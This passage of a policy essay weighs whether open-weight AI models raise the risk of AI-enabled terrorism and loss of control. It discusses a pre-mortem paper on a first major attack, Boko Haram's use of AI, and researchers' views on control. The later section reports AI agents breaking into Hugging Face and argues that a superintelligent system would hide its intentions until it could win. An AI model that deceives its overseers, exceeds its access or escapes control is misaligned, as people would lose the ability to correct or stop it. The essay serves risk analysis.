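Researchers can study how the first attack might happen before it occurs by doing a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that it has already happened and work out what led to it. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published through Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues studied how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such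 attack may happen.

Speaking to the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major event as an act of terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. He expects such an event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. In his view, a developer who uses every available safeguard can make a closed model "very secure", but has far fewer reliable safeguards for an open model.

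Casper expects credible risks within a year or two, and thinks they may already exist. He is most confident about hacking. Assuming a lag of about six months, he expects open-weight models to match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by around Christmas 2026, followed by a period of disruption that may not last. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major AI-assisted case has occurred.

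The forecast about the source may be hard to check. It would be wrong if the attackers used a closed model with excellent safeguards. But if they used a public model on their own computers, investigators might never learn which one, or that AI was involved at all. The forecast would also be unsurprising if true, because it rules out only well-protected closed models.

Similar predictions have failed before. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that American officials after 2001 feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but terrorists managed only crude weapons that killed few people. The article still concludes that AI and synthetic biology may make the fear realistic this time. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

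Terrorists have so far used AI mostly for conventional attacks. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. None of these cases caused mass casualties on the scale that AI companies warn about. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI laboratories should therefore treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

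The pre-mortem's threshold is well below Bostrom's. In 2017, NotPetya did about ten times the damage needed to meet the pre-mortem's threshold, without AI, and the world recovered. An attack just over the threshold would be the kind of warning Alexander expects, and Casper hopes the paper will help people prevent a second or third attack. The paper is therefore as much a plan for faster adaptation as an argument against relying on adaptation, but it offers less help against a first attack that kills millions.

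### Losing control of AI itself

The arguments so far concern people who misuse a model. Loss of control is a different risk, in which AI systems act against what people want and nobody can stop them. Most researchers who worry about this are thinking of systems much more capable than today's. Publishing weights could matter here because nobody can then switch off every copy.

Toner does not extend her case for adaptation to machines smarter than people. She writes that people have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of such machines, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work. But only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so she thinks export controls on chips are more useful against this risk than for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

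Toner's argument holds only if a system capable of escaping control stays with those few companies. If its developer published the weights, or a rival published an equivalent a few months later, the system would spread like any other open model. Governments would then face the same problem as with hacking or biology, without the experience that makes her hopeful about adapting to those.

Tse and colleagues, in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, find no substantial evidence that openness makes loss of control worse. That conclusion is reasonable for the models people have studied, but it is a weak guide to later ones because it depends on the assumption that signs of trouble would have appeared by now. Public models also produce less evidence of loss of control. OpenAI could examine its own records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, while someone whose downloaded model misbehaves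 may not notice or report it. But outside researchers can test a public model for such behaviour much more freely than a closed one.

Alexander worries more than Toner about AI taking over, and he wants people to act on that risk before any warning. He argues that a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. Yet he thinks open weights add little to the danger, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If developers have learned to keep their closed models under control, those models could warn people about the open ones and help prepare a defence. They would still have the advantage after a dangerous open model arrived.

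For this to work, developers would have to solve the control problem in closed models first, and Alexander himself says nobody knows how to do that yet. The lead would have to last, and six months would have to be enough. Closed models would also have to protect people who don't run them, including small organisations that get access late. Stopping a rogue system on thousands of private computers would require finding those computers, which may require the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

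If no closed developer solves the problem of controlling AI, open weights may hardly matter, because the most capable uncontrolled system would probably appear inside a leading company. The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks for this reason. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a laboratory, during testing or through an employee's mistake, as with OpenAI's agents in July. He adds that one person with access could leak a closed model, since it takes up only a few terabytes.

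The July incident supports his view of where accidents start. But a company can stop its own models, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. Stopping a public model would require everyone running a copy to notice the problem and decide to switch it off.
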